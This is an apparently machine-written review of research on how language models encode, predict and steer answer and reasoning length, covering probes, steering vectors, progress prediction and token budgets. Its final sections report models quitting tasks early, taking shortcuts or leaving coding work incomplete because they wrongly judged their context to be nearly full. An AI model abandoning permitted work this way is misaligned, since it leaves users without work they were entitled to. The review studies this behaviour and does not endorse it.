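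A more direct check is to measure the stopping probability itself. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) measures its average over all steps of an answer, under manipulations that a service provider could use to lengthen the answers its customers pay for. These manipulations lowered the average sharply, but stronger ones lowered it little further.

However, this average falls whenever answers get longer. If the stopping probability is 1 at the last step and 0 at every step before it, the average is 0.01 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.0025 for one of 400. The lower average therefore doesn't show that the manipulations acted on the end-of-sequence token directly.

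A better test compares models' stopping probabilities after the same text. *TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on training models for clinical dialogues about autism, gives each model a complete reference answer and tracks the model's stopping probability as it continues past that answer. Models trained with DPO, a common method for teaching a model which of two answers people prefer, had a lower stopping probability than models trained only to imitate examples.

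Researchers could test steering the same way, by running the steered and unsteered models over one fixed answer and comparing the odds of stopping after each token. If the vector mainly acts on the end-of-sequence score, the odds should change by a similar factor everywhere, even in the middle of a sentence.

**General disturbance.** The results at layers 8 and 16 fit this explanation best, since small changes in strength often led to improbable text or endless answers. A low negative log-likelihood does not rule out such failures, because repetitive text can be easy to predict. At layer 8 with α = +12, it was only 0.24, although every answer ran to the limit. At layer 24, disturbance is less likely for strengths between −8 and +8, where verbosity and a direct effect on the end-of-sequence token both remain plausible.

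### Removing or transplanting the signal

Erasing a length signal would be a better test of whether a model normally uses it. Researchers could replace the component along the probe's direction with its average over many answers, so it stays constant throughout an answer. If the model depends on the signal, its stopping points should become less accurate while the content stays sensible, and erasing random directions should do much less harm.

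The test should use requests in which the content doesn't determine where the response ends, such as 100 words about the planets rather than a list of them.

Transplanting the length signal from one answer into another allows a more precise prediction. Suppose a model answers the same request twice, with targets of 50 and 100 words. After 30 words, the first answer has 20 words left and the second has 70. If researchers copy the component for "20 left" into the longer answer at that point, it should end near word 50. If they instead copy the component from word 10 of the shorter answer, where 40 words remain, it should end near word 70. A vector for general brevity might shorten the longer answer in both cases, but it wouldn't produce those stopping points.

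In a transformer, a change at one token may not last, because at the next token the model can attend to the original prompt and text again and recompute the correct value. To make the change last, researchers would have to repeat the transplant at every later token, reducing the transplanted number each time, or change the target where the model stores it.

The countdown study of Llama-3.1-70B changed the stored target and found the predicted shift in single sentences, but it didn't test when the model emitted the end-of-sequence token.

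*Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026) tested the end-of-sequence decision directly in small recurrent networks. Each network had to copy a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then stop. After the instruction, the network received no further input, not even its own output. Its hidden state therefore had to contain everything it needed to finish the task, and the network could not reread the prompt to undo a change to that state.

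States with the same number of copies left were similar whatever the original instruction. The distance between them averaged 0.165 of the distance between states one copy apart. Dräger then used 256 sequences to learn a formula for converting a state into the corresponding state with one fewer copy left. For new sequences, applying the formula once, between two copies, made the networks stop exactly one copy earlier in 99.5% of cases. The whole output was correct in 94.4% of cases.

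Adding only the average difference between the two kinds of state, much like an ordinary steering vector, gave a correct output in 72.8% of cases. The full formula did better because its change could depend on the sequence the network was copying. The formula could change any part of the hidden state, so it didn't isolate a separate counter.

Dräger ran a removal test on linear state space models, which are recurrent networks whose hidden state changes by a fixed matrix multiplication at each step. In these models, the effect of the repeat instruction is spread over 64 planes that rotate at different rates. The contributions from these planes to the end-of-sequence score largely cancel out during copying and line up near the right stopping time. Dräger rotated each contribution by a random angle, which kept its size but destroyed this alignment. The models then stopped at the right time in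 at most 4.7% of runs, although they still copied at least 99.9% of the symbols correctly.

Dräger also used these models to run the random-vector control that the GSM8K experiment lacked. Dräger fitted one direction that could change the output from three copies to one, two or five, depending on its strength and sign. The direction could also change the output to four copies, a target not used in the fitting. Across these four targets, 91% to 97% of outputs were completely correct, compared with at most 0.1% for random vectors of the same size. The direction failed for six copies.

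This is strong evidence that these networks use a signal for how much remains, but the task can't show whether they track the number of copies or symbols left. Every sequence had eight symbols, so two copies left always meant 16 symbols left. Testing sequences of different lengths would distinguish the two.

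## Do reasoning models set the length of their thinking in advance?

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, with special tokens marking where the thinking starts and ends. It usually thinks longer on harder problems. One explanation is that the model estimates from the question how much thinking it will need. Another is that it keeps working until it has a solution that passes the model's own checks, which takes longer on a hard problem.

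In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a model plans the length of its thinking before writing any of it, and that it represents the plan as a single direction in its hidden state. The larger the hidden state's component along that direction, the longer the model thinks.

### Predicting the length from the question

The main experiments tested five reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on MATH, a set of competition problems labeled by difficulty from 1 to 5. Four were Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and the fifth was QwQ-32B. Sheng and colleagues saved the hidden state from each layer at the token that opens the thinking, then trained a linear probe to predict how many tokens of thinking would follow.

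On problems the probe had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the true lengths in the main result, and more than 0.8 for models of various sizes. Later layers gave better predictions, whereas Dong and colleagues got their best results from the middle layers of ordinary chat models.

A correlation of 0.84 means the predictions account for about 71% of the variation in length. But the problems range from routine exercises to hard competition questions, so a predictor based only on each problem's difficulty might also do well. The correlation doesn't show how much the probe improves on such a predictor.

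### One direction from easy to hard

To find the direction, the researchers averaged the hidden states at the opening token separately for each difficulty level, then subtracted the average for the easiest level:

vector for level i = (average for level i) − (average for level 1)

The four resulting vectors, for levels 2 to 5, pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99. Their magnitudes grew with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra thinking. The directions agreed slightly less in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, where the level-5 vector at one late layer had similarities of 0.90 to 0.94 with the others.

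Some of this agreement comes from subtracting the same average four times. If the five averages differed only by random noise of equal size, any two of the vectors would have a similarity of about 0.5. The measured values are far higher, so the hidden states move in a similar direction as problems get harder. A stricter test would compare the steps between neighbouring levels, because two vectors with lengths of 2.5 and 3 can have a similarity of 0.99 while the step from the first to the second has a similarity of only 0.74 with the first.

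### Steering the thinking

Sheng and colleagues added the average of the four vectors, multiplied by λ, to the hidden states at every layer and position. On maths problems, negative values of λ shortened the thinking and positive values lengthened it, while the final answers stayed about the same length. A vector for general verbosity would probably lengthen both.

Shorter thinking generally lowered accuracy. Moderate positive steering raised it slightly, as the percentages of correct answers show:

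| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.8 → 83.0 | 28.3 → 29.6 | 44.4 → 44.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.2 → 92.7 | 50.4 → 55.0 | 58.1 → 58.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 93.7 → 94.1 | 61.3 → 67.1 | 62.2 → 63.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.1 → 94.7 | 63.8 → 67.5 | 63.5 → 64.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 95.9 → 96.0 | 65.4 → 66.7 | 31.3 → 31.3 |

Outside AIME, every gain is smaller than one percentage point. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and each model answered them all eight times, so the largest gain, 5.8 points, is 14 more correct answers out of 240. Stronger steering did not improve accuracy further and sometimes reduced it. If the researchers chose the steering strength using the same problems, these figures also overstate the benefit.

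The effects were larger and less regular on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each cell gives the number of tokens, then the accuracy.

| Model | λ = −0.2 | No steering | λ = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022; 5.7% | 6,998; 33.9% | 8,380; 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886; 15.4% | 6,366; 50.8% | 5,137; 50.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266; 17.4% | 5,881; 55.8% | 7,274; 54.3% |
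| QwQ-32B | 6,490; 48.4% | 8,088; 60.6% | 9,863; 55.9% |

Under strong negative steering, three of the models scored well below the 25% that guessing would give, so they must often have failed to give a valid answer. At this strength, the vector does more than end the thinking early. The 14B model also thought for less time when λ was positive, both here and when writing code, although a positive λ should make it think longer.

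Longer thinking can also reduce accuracy. On a task of predicting a program's output, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 8.7% to 26.3% when negative steering cut its response length from 4,682 to 1,972 tokens. Sheng and colleagues explain that this model tends to stop following the instructions in very long responses, and that the token limit cuts off some of those responses. On easy maths problems and general-knowledge questions, negative steering saved tokens without reducing accuracy.

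### The end-of-thinking token

Negative steering raised the score of the token that closes the thinking, and positive steering lowered it. Steering affected this token much more than the end-of-sequence token or randomly chosen tokens. The vector could therefore work mainly by making the closing token more or less likely, without changing any estimate of length.

Sheng and colleagues reject this explanation because changing the score directly gave poor results. When they multiplied the closing token's score by 0.8, all the models went on thinking for thousands of tokens and got almost nothing right. When they doubled the score, the 7B model thought for 1,013 tokens instead of 3,393, but its answers grew from 386 to 5,795 tokens and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 92% to 56%. Doubling the score hardly changed the 32B model's results.

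Multiplying the score is a poor comparison, however, because the effect depends on the original score. If the score is 30 where the thinking should end, a factor of 0.8 lowers it by 6 and divides the odds of stopping by about 400. If the score is negative, a factor of 2 makes stopping less likely. Adding the same small amount at every step would imitate the steering more closely.

The researchers also report that positive steering raised the scores of words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which models often write before reconsidering a problem. But the reported change for "Wait" is less than one ten-millionth, far too small to matter where they measured it.

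### Length or difficulty?

The vector's main weakness as evidence of planning is that the researchers built it by comparing hard problems with easy ones, so it may encode a problem's difficulty rather than a planned length. A stronger signal might lead the model to check its work more often and try more approaches, which would lengthen its thinking even if it had not planned a length.

Other evidence shows that hidden states contain information about difficulty before the thinking starts. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, 2026) cite earlier work in which linear probes predicted difficulty accurately, and they also train such probes on the last token of the prompt.

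Sheng and colleagues fed the steering vector to the length probe and got positive predictions at most layers. This doesn't show that the vector represents length rather than difficulty, because a difficulty vector would also produce positive predictions if harder problems need more tokens. Their calculation also includes the probe's constant b, so even a vector of zeros would give a prediction of b.

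In another test, they used a known attack to make models overthink ordinary questions, and the probe predicted longer thinking for the altered questions. This is closer to what the claim requires, because the attack doesn't make the original question harder. But the attack changes the prompt, so the probe may have responded to the altered text.

To tell whether the direction encodes planned length or difficulty, researchers need problems that are easy but long, and others that are hard but short. Adding forty two-digit numbers is easy but takes many steps, while a puzzle that depends on one unlikely insight can be hard and have a short solution. The component along the direction should be larger for the addition if the direction encodes planned length, and larger for the puzzle if it encodes difficulty. Researchers should compare the length of the model's actual thinking, because a model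 may search for a long time before it finds the insight.

Another test would be to give a model the same problem with different instructions about how long to think, which would keep the difficulty fixed. This would work best with a model that follows such instructions reliably, such as the one Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained in *L1* to keep its thinking to a length stated in the prompt.

Researchers could also check whether the probe predicts length among problems of equal difficulty. MATH's difficulty labels are too rough for this. Gjølbye and colleagues estimated difficulty from how often 32 models solved each problem, and their estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the labels. Two level-5 problems may therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and a probe could predict length within level 5 from difficulty alone.

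Some steering vectors come from differences in thinking length instead. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) derives a vector from a single example with a long and a short version of the reasoning. The vector could lengthen or shorten the thinking of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on school maths while maintaining accuracy. Lin and colleagues take a similar approach in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), they apply principal component analysis to the differences between the hidden states of fast and slow thinking.

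These vectors make it less likely that steering works only by changing a problem's apparent difficulty. But they come from reasoning that a model has already written, so they may capture a hesitant or concise style and be weak evidence of what the model had planned. Sheng and colleagues took their vector before the reasoning started, when a plan would have to be present, but they derived it by comparing questions of different difficulty, so it may represent difficulty rather than planned length.

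The steering experiments also don't test when the model sets the length, because they add the vector throughout the thinking. If the model plans the length in advance, changing the plan at the start should be possible. It would be much stronger evidence for a plan if adding the vector only at the opening token still changed the length by the predicted amount.

### Progress is not the same as tokens remaining

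Other researchers have looked for signals during the thinking itself, usually for relative progress, the fraction of the thinking that the model has finished. At token t of a chain of thought with T tokens, this is p = t/T. The number of tokens left is then

remaining length = t × (1 − p)/p

A model halfway through its reasoning has 500 tokens left if it is at token 500, and 5,000 left if it is at token 5,000. A probe could estimate its progress correctly in both cases without relying on a token count. It might instead detect whether the model is restating the question, trying an approach or checking a result.

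Small errors in measuring progress can also mean large errors in the estimated number of tokens left. Suppose a model has written 1,000 tokens and has 4,000 left, so its true progress is 20%. A reading of 30% implies 2,333 tokens left, and a reading of 10% implies 9,000.

In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided chains of thought into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to tell which part a token came from. They used about 25,000 maths questions and three models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The best probe, on the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, was off by 1.1 parts on average. On chains longer than 16,000 tokens, which the researchers left out of the training data, accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%.

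Random guessing is a weak baseline. In a separate test on competition maths, the researchers compared the probes with a predictor that divides the current position by the average length for that model and dataset. The table shows the average errors in percentage points for the two smaller models.

| Model and length of thinking | Best of six probes | Position divided by average length |
|---|---|---|
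| DeepScaleR-1.5B, up to 16,000 tokens | 15.7 | 18.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, longer | 32.0 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, up to 16,000 tokens | 19.2 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, longer | 15.0 | 22.2 |

The comparison favors the probes because the table shows the best of six on the same data. It also favors the position predictor, which uses the average length of the chains it is tested on. The rows for longer thinking cover only 36 and 30 chains. On this evidence, the hidden states probably contain some information beyond position, but much of the probes' success could come from position and expected length, as Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues themselves warn.

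They also trained the models to write a progress percentage at intervals in their thinking. During some of the training, they hid earlier percentages so that the model couldn't simply continue the sequence. On maths, Qwen3-4B's reports were off by 16 points on average, compared with 24 for the position predictor. Extrapolating from the model's previous report at a constant rate gave an average error of 17 points, so each new report added little to the last. Qwen3-0.6B's reports were off by 28 points, slightly worse than the 25 points expected from always reporting 50% if the reports were evenly spread.

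On logic and spatial puzzles, Qwen3-4B was again off by 16 points, but an estimate made by dividing the position by the median length for each task was off by only 6.

To measure how much of the error comes from random sampling, the researchers stopped chains at six places and sampled eight continuations from each. The progress implied by these continuations varied by 2.7 percentage points on average for Qwen3-4B, or 6.5% of its mean value, and by 6.5 points for Qwen3-0.6B, or 16.8%. Most of the error in the reports therefore came from poor estimates rather than chance.

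This sampling method could also help test whether models plan the length in advance. Some of the stopping places came late, when most of the length was already fixed. Repeating the experiment from the first token would show how much the question alone determines the length.

### Speeding up the thinking

In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) also trained a linear probe to predict relative progress, then used its weights to shorten the thinking. They studied two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A small neural network predicted progress no better than the linear probe, but a recurrent network that read the hidden states in sequence did better than both.

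Predicted progress often fell when a model began to check its solution by another method, and it tended to fall at words such as "wait", "hmm" and "again". This matches the jump in predicted remaining length that Merzouk and colleagues found at "Wait". Here too, the probe may be responding only to the words.

To speed up the thinking, Eisenstadt and colleagues added the probe's weights θ, multiplied by α, to the hidden state at the last layer. They tested the Qwen model on 420 problems from MATH-500 with different token limits. One baseline was a "concise" prompt, which asked the model to avoid unnecessary detail and stop straight after the answer.

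| Method | Correct, limit 512 | Wrong, limit 512 | Correct, limit 2,048 | Wrong, limit 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 36 | 2 | 278 | 2 |
| Concise prompt | 53 | 6 | 316 | 5 |
| Steering, α = 100 | 100 | 6 | 284 | 12 |
| Steering and concise prompt | 148 | 12 | 300 | 37 |

The remaining problems had no answer before the limit. Steering helped most when the limit was tight, because it let the model finish more answers before the cutoff. With 2,048 tokens, the concise prompt alone did better than either form of steering. At the higher limit, adding steering to the concise prompt raised wrong answers from 5 to 37 in Eisenstadt and colleagues' own counts, which contradicts their claim that steering did not raise the error rate. For the Llama model at that limit, steering alone reduced correct answers from 112 to 102.

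They conclude that the progress direction is an active control signal in the model's computation. Their intervention can't show this, because it comes after all the attention layers. In the formula for choosing the next token, replacing h with h + αθ changes the score of token v from u_v · h + c_v to

u_v · h + c_v + α(u_v · θ)

Each token's bonus or penalty is the same at every step, apart from a possible rescaling of the hidden state before scoring. No later part of the model can use the altered progress. If the direction raises the scores of words that usually come near the end and lowers the scores of words such as "wait", the thinking will be shorter whether or not the model tracks its progress. The study reports no comparison with random directions or with a predictor based on token position.

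### Thinking that ends too soon

Very short thinking can be a sign of failure. *ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) found that models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output were unusually inaccurate when they thought only briefly, even though one would expect them to think briefly on easy questions.

They collected answers to 1,000 school maths problems and separated those with more than 1,000 tokens of thinking from those with fewer than 100. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the thinking tokens in each group and subtracted the short group's average from the long group's. Adding the resulting vector lengthened the thinking of all three models they tested. On school maths, this raised the 8B model's accuracy by about 10% but lowered the 1.5B model's by about the same amount. Middle layers had the largest effect.

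Sun and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that push the hidden state towards short thinking. They averaged each head's output over the short examples and measured how far it pointed in the short-thinking direction. The strongest 2% of heads were mostly in the middle layers.

ThinkEdit changes the weights of these heads permanently. If v is the direction scaled to length 1 and C is a head's output, the edit replaces C with

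C − (C · v) v

If v = (1, 0), the edit changes an output of (−3, 4) to (0, 4), which removes the head's push towards short thinking and keeps the rest of its output. The edit removes the component along v whatever its sign, so the head can't push towards long thinking either. The edit affects about 0.1% of the model's parameters.

The table shows accuracy before and after the edit, and the change in average thinking length across all the tests. Level 5 is the hardest level of MATH.

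| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | MATH, level 5 | Shortest 5% of answers, level 5 | Average length of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 90.8 → 93.5 | 90.3 → 91.2 | 89.4 → 95.8 | +3.5% |
| Llama-8B | 82.3 → 89.0 | 85.5 → 85.9 | 78.6 → 95.6 | +3.6% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 79.2 → 83.3 | 75.5 → 74.9 | 91.5 → 93.8 | −6.7% |

The improvement on school maths is clear, but the figures for the shortest answers are harder to interpret. In the Llama model, the accuracy of the shortest 5% of answers rose by 17 points, while their average length rose only from 618 to 791 tokens. However, the shortest 5% before and after the edit can be answers to different problems. If the model no longer ends its answers to a few hard problems early, answers to easier problems take their place, and accuracy in this group rises even if overall accuracy hardly changes.

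Some of the benefit also has little to do with length. On multiple-choice elementary maths questions, the Qwen-1.5B model's accuracy rose from 68.5% to 86.2%, largely because the edited model was better at choosing one of the listed options. The direction may therefore represent a careless or abrupt way of answering that leads to short thinking, among other effects.

Subtracting the averages to find the direction also partly compares early tokens with late ones, because chains of thought with fewer than 100 tokens contain only early tokens, while most tokens in chains of more than 1,000 come later. Using only the first 100 tokens of the long chains would make the comparison fairer. It would also show whether the model's state already differs at the start, as it must if the model plans the length in advance.

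### How length distorts the path of the hidden states

Gjølbye and colleagues found a similar distortion when they studied how hidden states move during thinking. They treated the hidden states at one layer as points along a path and measured its directness:

directness = (distance from first point to last) / (total distance travelled)

Directness ranges from 0, for a path that returns to its start, to 1, for a straight path. Longer paths tend to be less direct even when the movement is otherwise the same. In a random walk with equal steps, the expected directness after N steps is about 1/√N, or roughly 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 2,500. If a model thinks longer about hard problems, its path will look less direct on them for this reason alone.

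The researchers studied 500 problems each from competitive programming, maths and Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic puzzle. They compared six reasoning models with similar models without reasoning training. For each model and layer, they estimated how directness depends on the logarithm of the number of tokens, subtracted that estimate and correlated the remainder with difficulty.

Before the correction, harder problems were associated with less direct paths. After it, they were associated with more direct paths in all three domains, though not equally in all models. The table gives the median correlations after the correction.

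| Domain | Reasoning models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Maths | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The two kinds of model differ greatly only on programming. Prompt probes for difficulty showed no matching difference there, so the reasoning models' more direct paths are probably not just a result of clearer information about difficulty before they start.

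If the fitted curve has the wrong shape, the correction leaves some of the effect of length, which can look like an effect of difficulty because difficulty and length rise together. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore also tried other curves and compared chains of thought of similar length. Matching on length would also help studies of planning, because it keeps a difference in the number of tokens from being mistaken for a difference in what the model had represented.

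## Can models say how much they have written or have left?

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, the model has written 300 tokens of an answer that will have 500, and its context window holds 8,000. The model has to forecast the answer's final length of 500 tokens. It can get the current total of 1,300 by counting text it can already attend to. To work out that 6,700 tokens of the window are free, it needs both that count and the window's size, which it has access to only if the size is stated in the text or was learned in training. A model could therefore estimate one of these numbers well and the others badly.

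### How long will the answer be?

Dong and colleagues, whose probes predicted answer length from the prompt's hidden states, also asked the models for their own estimates. They told the chat models to estimate the number of tokens in their answer before writing it. The base models saw sample questions with the correct lengths filled in. On questions from UltraChat, the base models' estimates had almost no rank correlation with the true lengths. Most chat models did only slightly better, and their estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions.

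The low scores mean that the estimates hardly distinguished long answers from short ones. This could happen if a model gave nearly the same round number for most questions. Confusion about units, such as counting words instead of tokens, can't explain the scores, because a rank correlation depends only on order.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about their answers than they can explicitly access. This is possible because information that a probe can read from a model's hidden states doesn't always affect the output. To write "300" rather than "100", the model's later layers have to convert information about length into a higher score for "300". A probe learns such a conversion from examples that pair hidden states with true lengths. Training does little to teach the model this conversion, because ordinary text rarely states how many tokens will follow.

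Training can teach a model to state the length of its answers, as Zheng and colleagues showed by fine-tuning Vicuna. But a model trained this way may learn which questions get long answers without using any internal plan, so its success doesn't show that it has gained access to the information a probe reads.

The comparison with probes has two further weaknesses. The probes had trained on many of the same model's answers, while the chat models received no examples. Dong and colleagues also collected the estimates in a separate run and compared them with answers the models had written earlier, without the request for an estimate. This prevents a model from writing to match its estimate, but the request changes the prompt and may change the answer. If a question originally produced 400 tokens and the new prompt leads to 150, an estimate of 150 is correct for the new answer but counts as a large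 error. Comparing each estimate with both answers would show how much this matters.

### How long is the text so far?

Counting existing text should be easier than predicting how much is still to come. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that edit their own context, deleting or summarising old material to make room. To do this at the right time, a model needs some idea of how full its context is. The researchers gave three models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same 50 inputs of different lengths and asked how many tokens the context contained. They compared the answers with the counts reported by the companies that run the models.

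GPT-5.4's estimates were closest to the true length, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's tended to be too low. On longer inputs, the models repeatedly gave the same values, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400 tokens. Noisy counting would produce estimates scattered around the true length, so the repeated values look more like habitual answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that they come from token counts in the models' training data.

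The researchers then inserted a correct token count a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the input. The estimates improved, and they improved more when the count was closer to the question. This would happen even if the models became no better at judging length. A model that underestimates any text by 20% would miss by 2,000 tokens on an input of 10,000. If it read a correct count at token 2,500 and estimated only the rest, it would miss by 1,500, and with a count at token 7,500 it would miss by 500. The hints show that models can use a count they have read and add to it.

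Probes seem to do better on this question too. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the last token of finished answers and could read the accumulated length from the second layer onwards. They interpret this as a running count, although a probe can also get the length from position signals. They also tested different models and texts, so asking a model for its estimate and probing its hidden states on the same inputs would better show how large the gap is.

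A model's count of characters can affect what it says. When inserted characters disrupted Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of the characters in a line, its answers about which of two lines was shorter changed. Comparing two lengths may be easier than stating one, because the model doesn't have to turn the count into a number.

### How much more will a task use?

An agent is a model that works on a task over several turns, calling tools such as a search engine and reading the results. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can predict how much more of a resource they will use before they finish. This "remaining budget" is closer to the remaining length of an answer than to the unspent part of an allowance. For example, an agent that has used 900 tokens of a 2,500-token limit has 1,600 left, but it might need 400 or 3,000 more to finish. Lin and colleagues asked agents to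 predict how many more they would use.

They used four environments:

- Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes to target squares, with a limit of 2,500 tokens.
- Search-R1 contains questions that require combining several search results, with a limit of 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench contains reported problems in real software projects, with a limit of 160 turns.
- Warehouse is a simulation of managing stock for 24 weeks, with limits on money, time and storage space.

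The researchers first let each agent work without a limit and recorded its actions and usage. They then replayed the record up to each turn, added a summary of the usage so far, and asked the same model for lower and upper bounds on how much more it would need. The model could also declare the task impossible. The summary gave the usage so far, so the agents didn't have to count their own tokens.

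The table shows how often the interval contained the true remaining use, in runs that succeeded.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

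Only one of the 20 rates reaches 50%. But a hit rate is hard to interpret without the width of the intervals, because a wide enough interval always succeeds. When Lin and colleagues trained a smaller model to give intervals 1,000 tokens wide on Sokoban, it was right more than 90% of the time, though such an interval covers two fifths of the whole limit. They therefore also used a score that rewards narrow intervals:

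score = 1 − (width of the interval) / (true remaining use)

The score is zero if the interval misses the true value or is at least as wide as that value. If an agent needs 1,000 more tokens, the interval from 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. The intervals from 500 to 2,500 and from 600 to 900 both score zero, the first because it is 2,000 tokens wide and the second because it misses 1,000.

Chance accounts for some of the misses, since the researchers recorded only one continuation from each point. But it doesn't readily explain why, in all 20 combinations of model and environment, more intervals were too low than too high.

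The agents were also slow to predict failure. In runs that would fail, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Even so, stopping each run at the first "impossible" rating would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Almost none of the saving came from Search-R1, where most runs are short.

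Lin and colleagues argue that predicting usage is a separate ability from doing the task. On Search-R1, for instance, Opus solved more problems than Sonnet, but Sonnet's intervals contained the true value more often. Their overall evidence is that task success and the quality of the estimates had a correlation of only about 0.35. With so few combinations of model and environment, this figure is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one.

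For Warehouse, they compared the agents with a simple extrapolation that assumes constant spending per turn. If an agent has spent $30,000 after 3 of the 12 turns, the rule predicts it will spend another $90,000. The agents usually predicted storage use better than the rule did, especially early on, but the rule was often about as good for money. The agents' estimates therefore contain more than extrapolation for storage, but may add little for money.

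### Budget information supplied as text

Deployed models often receive information about their limits as text. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers, describes two messages that the server automatically adds for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The first is in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation, and gives the size of the context window as 200,000 tokens. The second appears after each tool call and reports usage, for example 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining.

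Anthropic calls this context awareness and says no other model receives these messages. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Context windows* also listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and said Anthropic trains Claude to use the information so it can keep working to the end without guessing how many tokens remain.

A model with this feature may still have to estimate between updates. If it reads that 165,000 tokens remain and then writes 8,000, it has 157,000 left, but the text still says 165,000 until the next tool call.

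Several newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, can receive a more frequent countdown. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer sets a token budget for all the model's work on one user message, and the server inserts the number of tokens left as the model works. The table follows an example from the documentation in which Claude has a budget of 100,000 tokens to check a software project for security problems.

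| Request | Tokens counted | Countdown afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 for thinking and a tool call | about 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 for the tool's result, 4,000 for thinking and another call | about 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 for the second result, 6,000 for the final report | about 81,000 |

The developer's software sends the whole conversation again with every request, but the countdown includes each token only once. The countdown can therefore differ from both the free space in the context window and the total text sent.

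Anthropic describes the budget as advisory, and Claude may exceed it to finish an action. A separate setting acts as the cutoff. If a developer replaces old messages with a summary, the server's count can omit earlier usage. The developer then has to supply the amount remaining, and the countdown continues from that figure even if it is wrong.

If a model slows down or finishes early after such a message, it can act on a number in its text. To test whether it also infers how much room is left, researchers could give it the same text with different stated limits, or texts of different lengths with no stated limit.

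### Behaviour near a perceived limit

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes something close to the experiment with different limits, though the company was trying to fix a product, its coding agent Devin. When engineers ran Devin on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model began to summarise its progress and finish tasks as it approached the end of its context window. It sometimes took shortcuts or left work incomplete even though plenty of room remained. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

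Instructions at the start of the prompt didn't prevent the behaviour, so the engineers repeated them at the end. They had more success when they switched on a context window of 1 million tokens but limited use to 200,000, and the model then worked normally. At 150,000 tokens, it would have had 25% of the smaller window left but 85% of the larger one, although the real limit was the same. This suggests that the behaviour depended on the size of the window the model appeared to have, not only on the amount of text in it.

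If the server stated the window size in these runs, as Anthropic's documentation describes, the engineers had in effect changed a number in the text the model read. That does not easily explain Cognition's report that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and gave very precise wrong figures, since a model that simply repeated a correct message would not do this. The model may have adjusted an old figure badly, or the messages may not have reached it in Devin. Cognition published no measurements or examples that would distinguish these possibilities.

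*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of context anxiety. The researchers gave six reasoning models 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The puzzles required from 7 to 4,095 moves, since each extra disk roughly doubles the number. A panel of language models checked each chain of thought for statements that the task was too long or exceeded the available tokens. The researchers attributed a failure to anxiety if the model gave up with such a claim, and to a lack of capability if it tried and got the solution wrong.

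| Model | Share of failures classified as anxiety |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that caused Cognition's difficulties, rarely failed in this way. Giving up on a long puzzle and rushing the end of a coding session may be different behaviours, though they share a name.

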